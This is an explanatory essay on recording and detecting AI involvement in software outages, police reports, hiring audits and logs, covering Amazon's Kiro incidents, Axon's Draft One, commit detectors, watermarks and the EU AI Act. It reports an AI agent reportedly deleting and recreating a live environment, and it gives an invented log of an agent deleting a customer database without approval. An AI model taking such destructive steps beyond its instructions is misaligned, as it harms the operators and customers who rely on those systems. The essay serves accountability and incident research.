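Knowing the total amount of AI code would help in only some of these cases. A researcher who learned from a survey that AI had written 4,000 of the changes could assume that the 3,000 unmarked ones were as flawed as the marked ones. This works when the marks are random, because subtracting 90 flaws from the 150 in the unmarked group leaves 60 among 6,000 human changes, or 1%. When the careful people keep the marks, the researcher would subtract only 45 flaws from 165, estimate a rate of 2% for human code, and still wrongly conclude that AI code was safer.

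To avoid this, somebody has to find out where a random sample of the unmarked changes came from, because a larger sample of marked commits would not help. They could perhaps ask the people who submitted the changes and promise not to name them.

Much research on AI-written code still has to rely on code marked as AI-written. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers commits by five coding assistants in more than 6,000 GitHub repositories, all identified by explicit marks. It checks the code automatically just before and just after each commit. This is a sound way to see what those commits added or repaired, but it doesn't show whether unmarked AI code has the same problems. *Agent or Human?* (2026) recommends treating signature-based counts as a lower bound on agent activity. The flaw rate among marked commits, however, could be higher or lower than the rate among all AI commits.

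### Amazon's outages

Outside investigators can inspect the code and history of an open-source project, but when a company's own systems fail, they usually have only what the company publishes and what its employees tell journalists. Two disputes over outages at Amazon show how much these sources can leave unresolved.

Part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours in December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

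Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said that Kiro normally asks for permission before acting, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that the outage affected only a spending tracker for customers, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second AWS outage had involved AI. But it started requiring a colleague's review before engineers get access to live systems.

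The other dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week around the start of March 2026. One of them kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon called engineers to a meeting about the site's reliability, and the Financial Times saw the briefing note for it. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the newspaper's story. The note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of AI for which the company had not yet established safeguards.

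Somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw both versions. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report on a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, who planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than it should have. It called the meeting routine, denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and said the Financial Times had corrected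 parts of its original story.

Much of both accounts could be true. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an "AI-assisted change", even if no AI wrote any code. The accounts may also cover different periods. Roytburg writes that the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's denial covers "recent" incidents from a single week. Amazon's statement could be accurate for that week and still leave out several earlier incidents.

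The deletion could have been meant to hide an embarrassing fact or to correct a mistake. People write briefing notes in a hurry, and a colleague who knew the incidents better may have seen that the draft exaggerated AI's role. But Amazon sells Kiro and had told its managers to get 80% of engineers using it every week, so it had reason to protect the tool's reputation. The employees who spoke to journalists may have had motives too, since Amazon was pressing them to use AI while cutting tens of thousands of jobs.

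An outsider would need to know who deleted the words and why, which changes preceded each incident, and what the AI tools had suggested or done. Amazon probably has most of this information. It writes an internal "Correction of Error" report after incidents but has not published the reports for these outages.

### Involvement and cause are separate entries

In its explanation of the shopping-site incident, Amazon said that an AI tool gave an engineer bad advice and that the cause was unrelated to AI. These statements are easy to confuse, but the first is a fact about AI's involvement and the second is a judgement about what mattered most, so a reader can reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

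Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened with any tool or by hand, and the employee's excessive permissions would have let a person delete the environment too. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it, and an experienced engineer might have chosen a less drastic fix. In that case, the outage required both the loose permissions and the agent's choice, and changing either could have prevented it.

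An incident record should therefore have separate fields for AI involvement and cause. The AI involvement field should contain facts that an investigator can check, such as the tool, its version, what it did and who approved it. The cause field should contain the investigator's conclusion, which may change with new evidence. The table shows such a record for the two Amazon incidents, as far as the public accounts allow.

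| Field | Kiro outage, December 2025 | Shopping-site incident, reviewed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool involved | Kiro | An AI tool that Amazon did not name |
| What the tool did | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the Financial Times's sources | Drew inaccurate advice from an outdated wiki |
| What people did | Let an engineer have broader permissions than expected | Followed the advice |
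| Cause, according to Amazon | Misconfigured access controls | A user error that Amazon's systems allowed to spread |
| Missing evidence | Kiro's log and the permission settings | The tool's answer and the wiki page |

A company that records AI involvement only when it considers AI the cause will lose most of the information about that involvement. Suppose it has 40 outages in a year after making 10,000 changes to its systems. AI helped with 2,000 of the changes, and 20 of the outages followed an AI-assisted change. Managers attribute two of those outages to AI and the other 18 to user error. Someone who reads only the recorded causes will think AI was behind 5% of the outages, although half of them followed a change that AI helped with.

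If the record had a separate field for AI involvement, the reader could see that 20 of 2,000 AI-assisted changes (1%) led to an outage, compared with 20 of 8,000 other changes (0.25%). This fourfold difference would give the company good reason to look again at the 18 user errors, though it would not prove that the AI tools were at fault, because engineers may use them for riskier jobs. A record that contained only causes would not show the difference. The calculation also requires the company to record AI involvement in changes that went well.

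Recording AI involvement separately can also make disclosure easier. An engineer may be more willing to write that an AI tool was involved if doing so doesn't mean admitting they trusted it too much, though managers could still treat the entry as an admission.

### Tracing everything a faulty model produced

Once investigators find the cause of one incident, they need to know where else the same fault might be. Say a software company learns that one version of a coding model often wrote code that didn't check users' permissions, and that its engineers used this version for three weeks in May. The company has to find the changes the model wrote, test them, and warn any customers who installed the affected software.

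The model's developer can help by notifying customers who used a faulty version. But an engineer who used a private account to avoid their company's rules would not be listed under the company's name.

Other traces in a project can narrow the search. Many coding agents read instructions from a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and its presence suggests that somebody prepared the project for the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of these also had commits that showed signs of Claude. An investigator could reasonably start with projects that contain the file, but the file doesn't show which lines the agent wrote or which version of the model it used.

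Segal and colleagues want security advisories to include a structured field for AI's role. The field would record separately whether AI wrote, reviewed, tested or documented the code, and name the person who accepted the change. They also ask projects to keep AI marks when they squash commits. A role field would have prevented any confusion between AI that caused a flaw and AI that helped to fix it, but only if somebody had filled it in truthfully.

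### Failures that repeat across organisations

A model can repeat a security mistake wherever people use it, while a person who misunderstands a security rule will usually repeat the mistake in only a few projects. Zhao told Georgia Tech's news service that an attacker who finds such a pattern in one AI-written project can scan thousands of others for it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which studied 1,000 leading GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, offers some evidence of this repetition. It found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suggests that the projects shared a model rather than a programmer.

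That study used software to recognise AI-written code, so detection errors could affect the result. People also copied insecure code from websites and textbooks long before language models existed, and two unrelated projects may have used the same tutorial. A record of which model wrote each piece would help tell these explanations apart.

No single organisation may see enough cases to notice a pattern. Imagine a model that leaves out a permission check in one of every 500 changes, and 20 companies that each use it for 100 changes. The chance that any one company will find the mistake twice is only

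$$1-0.998^{100}-100(0.002)(0.998)^{99}\approx 1.7\%.$$

Nearly every company would either find no cases or treat its one case as an accident. If the 20 companies pooled their records, they would have 2,000 changes, and the chance of at least two cases would be about 91%. But if only a random quarter of the changes named the model, investigators could link just 500 to it, and the chance would drop to about 26%. These figures assume that somebody eventually finds every flaw, so in practice the chances would be lower.

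Once investigators know what the faulty code looks like, they can search for it whether or not it is labeled as AI-written. Missing AI labels therefore do the most harm before anyone has noticed the pattern, and when there is no code to search. If an AI tool gives engineers at ten companies the same bad advice and they carry it out by hand, as the Amazon engineer did, the advice may be recorded only in ten separate chat histories. If all ten incidents were reported as user error, nobody would have a reason to compare them.

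### How public incident databases learn that AI was involved

Public databases of AI incidents are meant to collect such cases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors build entries mainly from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching news articles automatically. Generally, a company, a victim or a journalist has to make AI's involvement public before either the database or the monitor can record it.

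The Kiro outage became known as an AI incident because four people talked to the Financial Times. If they hadn't, any public record would have shown only a brief interruption to a tool for tracking cloud costs, and the editors of an AI incident database would have had no reason to include it. Such a database can't list these cases as "AI involvement unknown", because nobody submits ordinary outages to it. A vulnerability database lists flaws of every origin, so researchers can return to the unexplained ones when better evidence appears.

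News coverage favours some incidents over others. Reporters are more likely to hear of AI's role in an outage at Amazon, which has many employees and millions of customers, than in one at a small company that supplies software to hospitals. An incident also makes a better story if AI was clearly to blame. A researcher who used a database built from news coverage to compare companies might mainly be measuring how many journalists cover them and how freely their employees talk, much as the Radar's raw counts partly measure which tools add a signature to their output.

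Several articles about one incident can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Engadget, Ars Technica and Fortune all covered Amazon's outages, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* used the shopping-site incidents as a lesson for other companies. But the claims about AI's role came mostly from documents and employees that the Financial Times and CNBC had found. Amazon complained that other outlets kept repeating the Financial Times's original claims after the newspaper had corrected some of them. An editor who counted each article as separate confirmation would miss that the claims rested mostly on two sets of reporting, both of which Amazon disputed.

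A database could reduce these problems by recording who said AI was involved, what evidence they gave, and whether the company agreed. For the shopping-site incident, it could list the AI tool's bad advice as admitted by Amazon, the wider pattern of AI-assisted changes as mentioned in an internal draft, and the cause as disputed. Later investigators could then count the cases where everyone agrees AI was involved, without accepting anyone's view of who was to blame.

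## What happens when it is safer to keep no record at all?

In most of the cases so far, the missing evidence still existed somewhere. A trailer that a maintainer removed from a Linux patch survives in the public e-mail archives, and a court could order Amazon to hand over Kiro's logs. But if a system never saves what the AI produced, a court order can't recover it, and even an honest witness must rely on memory. Some companies prefer such systems because an opponent could use stored records against them.

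### How a police report loses its first draft

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a police report. In July 2025, an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found from police records and Axon's manuals that Draft One kept neither the AI's first draft nor any later version.

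An Axon product manager said at a roundtable that not storing drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors must disclose to the defence any important evidence that helps it, so a stored draft is one more document that somebody may have to find and hand over.

Suppose an officer questions two brothers after a fight and makes no arrest. While the officer is still talking, one brother murmurs "yeah" to show he is listening. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The software transcribes the recording, and the officer chooses the type of incident, types or dictates any extra details, and asks for a draft. In this example, the draft says the brother agreed that he threw the first punch. The officer fills in some bracketed gaps, misses the mistake, and types their name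 under a statement that the report is accurate. The officer then copies the text into the department's own records system and closes the browser tab, and the draft is gone.

AI systems do make mistakes of this kind. *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts a health worker's testimony that an AI system described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

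If prosecutors later charge the brother, his lawyer can play the recording to show that the report is wrong. But the lawyer can't establish whether the AI misread the "yeah" or the officer added the admission. An AI error would mean that the officer signed without checking carefully and that other reports may contain the same kind of error, while an addition by the officer would cast doubt on the rest of the officer's account. EFF pointed out in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say "the AI wrote that", which would be hard to disprove. An officer who said so truthfully would also have no proof.

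Running the recording through Draft One again would not settle the matter. A language model can write different drafts from the same audio, and Axon may have changed the model since. The new draft would also lack the details the officer typed or dictated, because Axon doesn't store them.

### What Axon's log records

Axon replied to the investigation in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that Draft One follows the usual practice of keeping only the final report and that the audit trail records each use. In another statement, the company said its safeguards make AI use "visible at every stage".

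The log shows that AI was involved. It records which officer requested the draft, the recordings they used, the type of incident, whether the officer added narration, and the full text of the statement the officer signed. The brother's lawyer could therefore prove that the officer used Draft One on this recording. But the log covers only the request and the signature, so it doesn't show who wrote which words.

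An Axon director defended Draft One's design by comparing it to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every draft. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, has two authors. That is a good answer because an officer's discarded wording adds little information about the incident, whereas the AI's draft is a separate account that the officer may simply have adopted.

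Draft One has some protections against careless use. By default, officers can't use it for felonies or arrests, but departments can lift both limits. A department can also make officers change between 10% and 40% of the words, or have the software insert absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. These settings encourage officers to read the draft but don't guarantee they check the facts. For example, moving words around counts as a change. Axon also told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

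Some departments couldn't tell which of their reports AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list these reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires a disclosure at the end of each AI-assisted report, searched for "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. EFF learned from e-mails that the police in Frederick could find such reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after they turned it off. Axon was tracking the reports internally all along and exported a list for the department. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers a whole department.

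Axon could compare drafts with final reports too. Its *FAQ* (2025), written about two weeks before EFF published its findings, describes a programme for participating police agencies in which an AI model compares the two, removes personal details and summarises the officer's edits. Axon built this for its own product development and can keep the summaries for up to seven years. They would not help the brother's lawyer, because they are meant to contain nothing that identifies a case.

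EFF concluded that Axon designed Draft One to avoid audits. The remark about headaches supports this, but the product manager also said police would not have to worry about "extra copies floating around", which is a reasonable concern when reports name victims and witnesses. Draft One also doesn't hide that an officer used AI, though it discards the evidence of how much the AI wrote.

### What an honest disclosure can cost the police

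The prosecutors of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, responded to these products by rejecting all police narratives written with AI's help. In a memo that EFF quotes, they cited "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" and said they hoped AI would become reliable enough later. The refusal keeps uncheckable text out of criminal cases. It also heavily penalizes disclosure, because an officer who admits using AI has to write the report again, while one who says nothing will probably have it accepted. Whether any officers there have hidden AI use is unknown.

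Disclosing AI use can lead a court to release a suspect even where the police allow AI, as happened in Arizona. In October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving and wrote that the man had driven at 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol and shown all six signs of intoxication in a field test. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper's report ended with a note that Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, had assisted. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, said he could not tell whether AI had written the allegations. He therefore couldn't find probable cause, the legal basis for holding someone, and released the man. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reported that the order did not end the case, but the man missed his next court date.

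The note attributed all the facts to the trooper but didn't identify which sentences came from Truleo. Without the note, the same allegations would probably have been enough to hold the man. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the commissioner had raised the same problem in a domestic violence case, and that the county's prosecutors then sent police proposed wording for disclosures. Better wording could help if it explains what the AI did, but an officer can explain that accurately only if they remember it or the software kept the draft. Another officer might learn from the case to leave the note out.

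### California requires police to keep the first draft

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies when AI drafts a police report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. According to *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, the report must name the AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings the AI used.

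During debate on the bill, its sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, told legislators that Draft One could already meet all the requirements with a change of settings. EFF said it could not, because Draft One discarded the first draft. Axon's response suggests that EFF was right. In its guide, Axon announces a new feature for December 2025 that lets American police agencies keep original drafts, and says the feature supports "new legislation". The feature is off by default, which Axon says is to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its policies.

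The table shows what the brother's lawyer could learn from Draft One with the new setting off and on.

| Question | Draft not kept | First draft kept |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer use Draft One on this recording? | Yes, from the log | Yes, from the log |
| Was the false admission in the AI's draft? | Unknown | Yes or no, from the draft |
| How did the final report differ from the draft? | Unknown | Known, by comparing them |
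| Did the AI get the admission from the audio or from the officer's added details? | Unknown | Often unknown |
| Who made each later edit? | Unknown | Unknown |

The fourth question matters because officers can give Draft One extra information before it writes. If an officer wrongly typed that the brother had confessed, the AI would include the confession in its draft, and the stored draft would make the error look like the software's. The log shows that the officer added details but not what they were. The last question would have been easier to answer under a July 2025 version of the bill, which would have required the audit trail to name everyone who changed a report.

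A department can also lose its drafts by choosing a setting that deletes each draft along with the recording it was based on. If the department keeps reports longer than recordings, using this setting would break California's law, and Axon warns administrators against it in that case. The software logs every deletion and every change to these settings, so a department that stopped keeping drafts would leave evidence. An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and pastes the answer into a report leaves no such evidence, and the law may not cover that use at all.

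### How the police responded, and whether anyone has checked

California's police chiefs and the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), which lobbies for police unions, opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, PORAC objected that defence lawyers would use the disclosure to attack an officer's account, even if AI had only corrected the grammar. PORAC also feared that honest mistakes in documenting AI use would look like falsification. The Arizona case supports the first worry, though AI had helped draft that report, not just correct it. PORAC's president later told KVPR (2025), a public radio station, that the final law was better than early drafts, which would have made departments keep every version of a report.

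Police departments have at least begun to write the policies the law requires. In a December order, the San Diego Police Department (2025) noted that every department needs such a policy, whether or not it uses AI.

When the governor signed the law, EFF promised to monitor whether departments obeyed it. Neither EFF nor the state appears to have published any results by early December 2026. Outsiders would find compliance difficult to check because California exempts police narratives from its public records law. They could instead request a department's Draft One settings and logs, which some agencies have given EFF and others have refused to release. The settings would show whether a department keeps its drafts, but not whether its officers disclose their use of other AI tools.

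### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

In New York City, an employer can avoid creating a record by giving an AI tool less weight, or by saying that it does. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who use an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion that people reached.

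If a tool scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter separately rates their experience, the employer needs an audit when the score counts for 60% of the decision and experience for 40%. It doesn't need one when each counts for half, although the tool may still determine who gets an interview in hundreds of cases. The employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to file an explanation.

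For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). An employer without an audit report may not use an automated hiring tool, may use one but give it little weight, or may be breaking the law, and a job applicant can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

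Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8; a lower ratio is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so if a tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them, which would make the published audits a selective sample. They may also have stopped using the tools, or most tools may simply pass the test.

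In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors could not confirm these because a company's website does not show how much weight its recruiters give to a score. To settle the question, an inspector would need the employer's scoring rules and records of past decisions, but an employer that considers itself exempt has little reason under this law to keep them.

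### Do lawsuits push companies to delete their logs?

The remark about Draft One is direct evidence that one company avoided storing AI output because of legal demands. We do not know how many others delete prompts and chat logs for this reason, but American law gives them an incentive. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can punish it for destroying them after that. Before then, it can usually delete records on a regular schedule unless another rule requires it to keep them. If a company erases its chats after 30 days and someone sues three months later, it may have nothing to hand over without having broken the law.

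Keeping no record can create legal risk, as Google's handling of staff messages shows. Many of its internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and this continued after the game company Epic sued it. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence, and told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt the company's case. Those chats were between people, but companies with AI logs must also decide how long to keep them.

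A lawsuit can also force a company to keep logs that it would normally delete. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. OpenAI usually erases deleted chats within 30 days and fought the order on privacy grounds. The order stopped applying to new chats that September. Other companies could conclude that they should store less to begin with, since a court can't demand records they deleted before anyone was likely to sue.

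Logs can also help a company in a lawsuit. A patent owner, for example, can use saved prompts to show that a person had the idea first. Companies therefore have reason to keep the logs they expect to help them and delete the ones they expect to harm them. If many companies do this, the surviving logs will make AI-assisted work look better supervised than it was.

### Privacy and cost

Privacy is a more respectable reason for deleting records quickly. Employees type medical details, customers' names and confidential plans into chatbots, and a hacker could steal any stored copy or a colleague could misuse it. European data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for.

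Privacy is a strong reason not to keep a company's general chat logs, which may contain personal questions that appear nowhere else. It is a much weaker reason not to keep Draft One's drafts, because the police already keep the recording and the final report, which contain most of the same personal details. Keeping the draft under the same restrictions adds little risk. California's legislators addressed a related danger, that vendors would reuse police data for other products, by limiting how vendors can use the data rather than requiring deletion.

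Storage cost is also a poor reason to delete police drafts. Draft One's longest standard draft is about 800 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes, so all 3,000 of Palm Beach County's reports would fit into about 15 megabytes, less than a few minutes of body-camera video. Finding, reading and redacting records costs far more. EFF cut its own request to ten reports after it saw the estimated price. A department may have to do that work whenever someone asks for drafts it has kept, but it can't produce a draft that a defendant needs if it has deleted it.

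## Can detectors and automatic logs replace honest disclosure?

When nobody has kept a record, an investigator can examine the finished work for signs of AI use without the cooperation of the person who may have hidden it. The AI system can also log its own actions as it works, so the record doesn't depend on anyone remembering or choosing to disclose them.

### Detecting agents' commits without signatures

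The October 2026 study *Agent or Human?* tested whether software can recognise a coding agent's commits without their signatures. The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects. About 170,000 carried the signature of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules, and the researchers labelled the rest human. They then deleted the signatures and the tools' names, trained several detectors on some of the projects and tested them on the others.

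Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the main test. The best detector used the words in the commit message and the changed code. Given one agent commit and one human commit, it scored the agent's higher 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it caught only half of the agent commits, and only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents. Out of 10,000 commits, it would flag about 880, about 590 of them wrongly. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol did about as well as the simpler detectors.

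The detectors relied mostly on how much the agents wrote, so a person who explains every change at length looks like an agent. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector's score for Claude Code fell from 86% to 60%.

Agents missing from the training data were harder to detect. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector scored 52%, barely better than guessing. A detector based on features such as message length scored 70%, but it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the cutoff that had worked best for the other agents. It did better on Cursor, Devin and Jules, though the researchers had few commits from those agents to test.

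Performance also changed over time. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 scored 83% for Copilot in July 2025, 61% in May 2026 and 78% in August 2026, without retraining. The researchers suspect that a standard phrase in Copilot's messages became rarer and then common again.

### Mislabelled training data

Researchers train detectors on examples labelled "AI" or "human", but the "human" label often means only that nobody noticed any AI. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that a public dataset had labelled human because they came from people's accounts. Of these, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit agent identifiers, such as a trailer naming an AI tool or a link to an agent's work session. *Agent or Human?* cites this finding as a reason not to treat a human account as proof of human work.

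A detector trained on such labels learns to classify some agents' writing as human, so it may miss similar writing later. Wrong labels also distort test results, because researchers count a false alarm when the detector correctly flags a mislabelled pull request.

Ghaleb's detector had no access to the identifiers. Among the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39% contained an identifier. Ghaleb read the 40 with the highest scores and found that 14 disclosed AI use, another 16 had a layout typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive.

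The 33% figure in *Agent or Human?* may therefore be too low. Its human group excluded commits with a recognised signature, but could still contain AI work that was never signed. Suppose agents wrote 5% of the 9,410 "human" commits in the example above, and the detector caught half of those. About 235 of the 590 apparent false alarms would then be correct, and roughly 60% of all the detector's flags would be correct. Checking this would require finding out who wrote a sample of the unsigned commits.

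Some high accuracy figures come from tests that are easier than real use. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% for telling five agents apart, but the test included only pull requests from those five agents. Ghaleb's detector scored 0.89 out of 1 at separating agents from people, in samples where agents had written half of the pull requests. If agents had written a smaller share and the detector's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

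### Why a score is weak evidence about one person

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them, as explained earlier. The best detector in *Agent or Human?* flagged about 8.8% of all commits, and the correction brings this down to the agents' true share of 5.9%. But the estimate will be wrong if the error rates are out of date. If the agents changed their style and the detector caught only a quarter of their commits, the same calculation would give about 2.5%, even though they were as active as before. Researchers therefore have to keep measuring the error rates on recent work of known origin.

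No such correction is possible for a single contributor. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 80% means only that AI wrote about 80 of every 100 commits with that score. It doesn't show whether a particular commit is one of the other 20. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who always writes long messages may be flagged every time for the same reason. The score is even less useful after an incident, since an investigator can't learn from it what the agent's instructions were or who approved the change.

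*Agent or Human?* describes a dispute that a detector would be unlikely to settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that he or she judged to be probably AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent's signature. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence does not show who was right.

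False accusations can give people more reason to hide AI use. If a contributor admits to light AI editing, others may take this as proof that AI did everything, which discourages disclosure. Someone who hid AI use also has less to fear from a correct flag, because they can dismiss it as another of the detector's mistakes. People who used no AI may start to avoid a style that detectors associate with it, which would make detection even harder.

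### Watermarks and signed metadata

An AI system can add a watermark to its text, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, so that nobody has to judge by style whether AI wrote it. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favored half.

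In 200 words of human writing, about 100 would come from the preferred halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a text contains 140, the excess is

$$\frac{140-100}{\sqrt{200\times 0.5\times 0.5}}\approx 5.7$$

standard deviations, which would happen by chance in fewer than one human text in ten million. That is strong evidence that a model with this watermark produced the words. It does not show who used the model, or whether the ideas came from the model or the user.

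Ordinary editing weakens the pattern. If a person rewrites half of the text, it will have about 120 preferred words, with 70 in the untouched half and 50 in the new half. That total would occur by chance in roughly one human text in 350, which is too often to support an accusation when a school or journal checks thousands of texts. Translation replaces nearly all the words. Short passages contain too few words to test, and code is harder to watermark than prose because a program often leaves little choice about the next symbol.

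Signed metadata is a statement attached to a file, for example that a certain program generated an image on a certain date. The program computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint and the statement with a secret key. C2PA, an industry standard for pictures, video and other media, works this way. Anyone can check that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature can't prove that the statement is true or complete. If a person types a chatbot's answer into a document and signs it, the signature will be valid but the document won't mention the chatbot.

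This kind of mark is attached to the file, so it is easily lost when people copy the contents. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata. Many websites drop metadata when they compress an uploaded picture, and a paragraph pasted into an e-mail arrives as plain text. People do these things every day without meaning to hide anything, so a missing mark is very weak evidence of concealment. It is also weak evidence of human work, because many AI systems have never marked their output.

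### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act now makes some of these marks compulsory. Article 50 divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. *AI Act update*, from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, explains that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, video and audio. The Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing.

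Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it falls under the exemption for human-reviewed text described earlier.

According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the law classes a system as high-risk. The only delay concerned machine-readable marks. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add them. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers those systems too. FEDIL notes that nobody has to go back and label content published before August.

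Article 50 of the EU AI Act is meant to protect audiences, so it helps investigators only a little. The mark it requires must show that AI generated the content, but it doesn't have to identify the model's version, the prompt or the person who approved the result. The duty to label text applies only to text published to inform the public, so a company doesn't have to label an AI-assisted commit or an internal incident report.

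### Logs written by the system that acts

Even honest people find it hard to describe how they used AI. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) examines a device-design course at Cornell Tech that required students to disclose AI use. In 2025, 66% of 60 active student projects named an AI tool, but only 42% said what a tool had contributed. Some students may have named a model because it ran inside their device, so the 66% probably includes more than AI assistance. Parreira and colleagues don't think concealment is the main problem. Students used AI throughout their work, and a phrase such as "edited with AI" could describe either one pasted answer or many rounds of revision.

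An AI agent can record each step as it happens. Here is an invented log entry:

```
Time:         2026-05-12 14:03:22 UTC
Model:        ExampleAgent, version 2.1
Instruction:  "Free up space on the test server" (M. Ortiz)
Action:       Deleted customer database on the live server
Approval:     None requested; standing permission to delete
```

An investigator can use the time to match the deletion to the outage and look up what happened just before it, and the model version to find everything else the same model did. Comparing the instruction with the action shows that Ortiz asked for something harmless and that the agent went to the wrong server. The approval line leads to whoever gave the agent standing permission to delete databases. If Ortiz had written the report from memory, or to avoid blame, any of these facts could be missing.

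The log should also include the web pages and documents that the agent read, since they may have contained hidden instructions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls still miss many serious failures, such as confusion about who was supposed to check the AI's work. If Ortiz had clicked "approve", the log would not show whether Ortiz had read the request. Recording when the request appeared would help, because approval of a 500-line change two seconds later would show that Ortiz could not have reviewed it.

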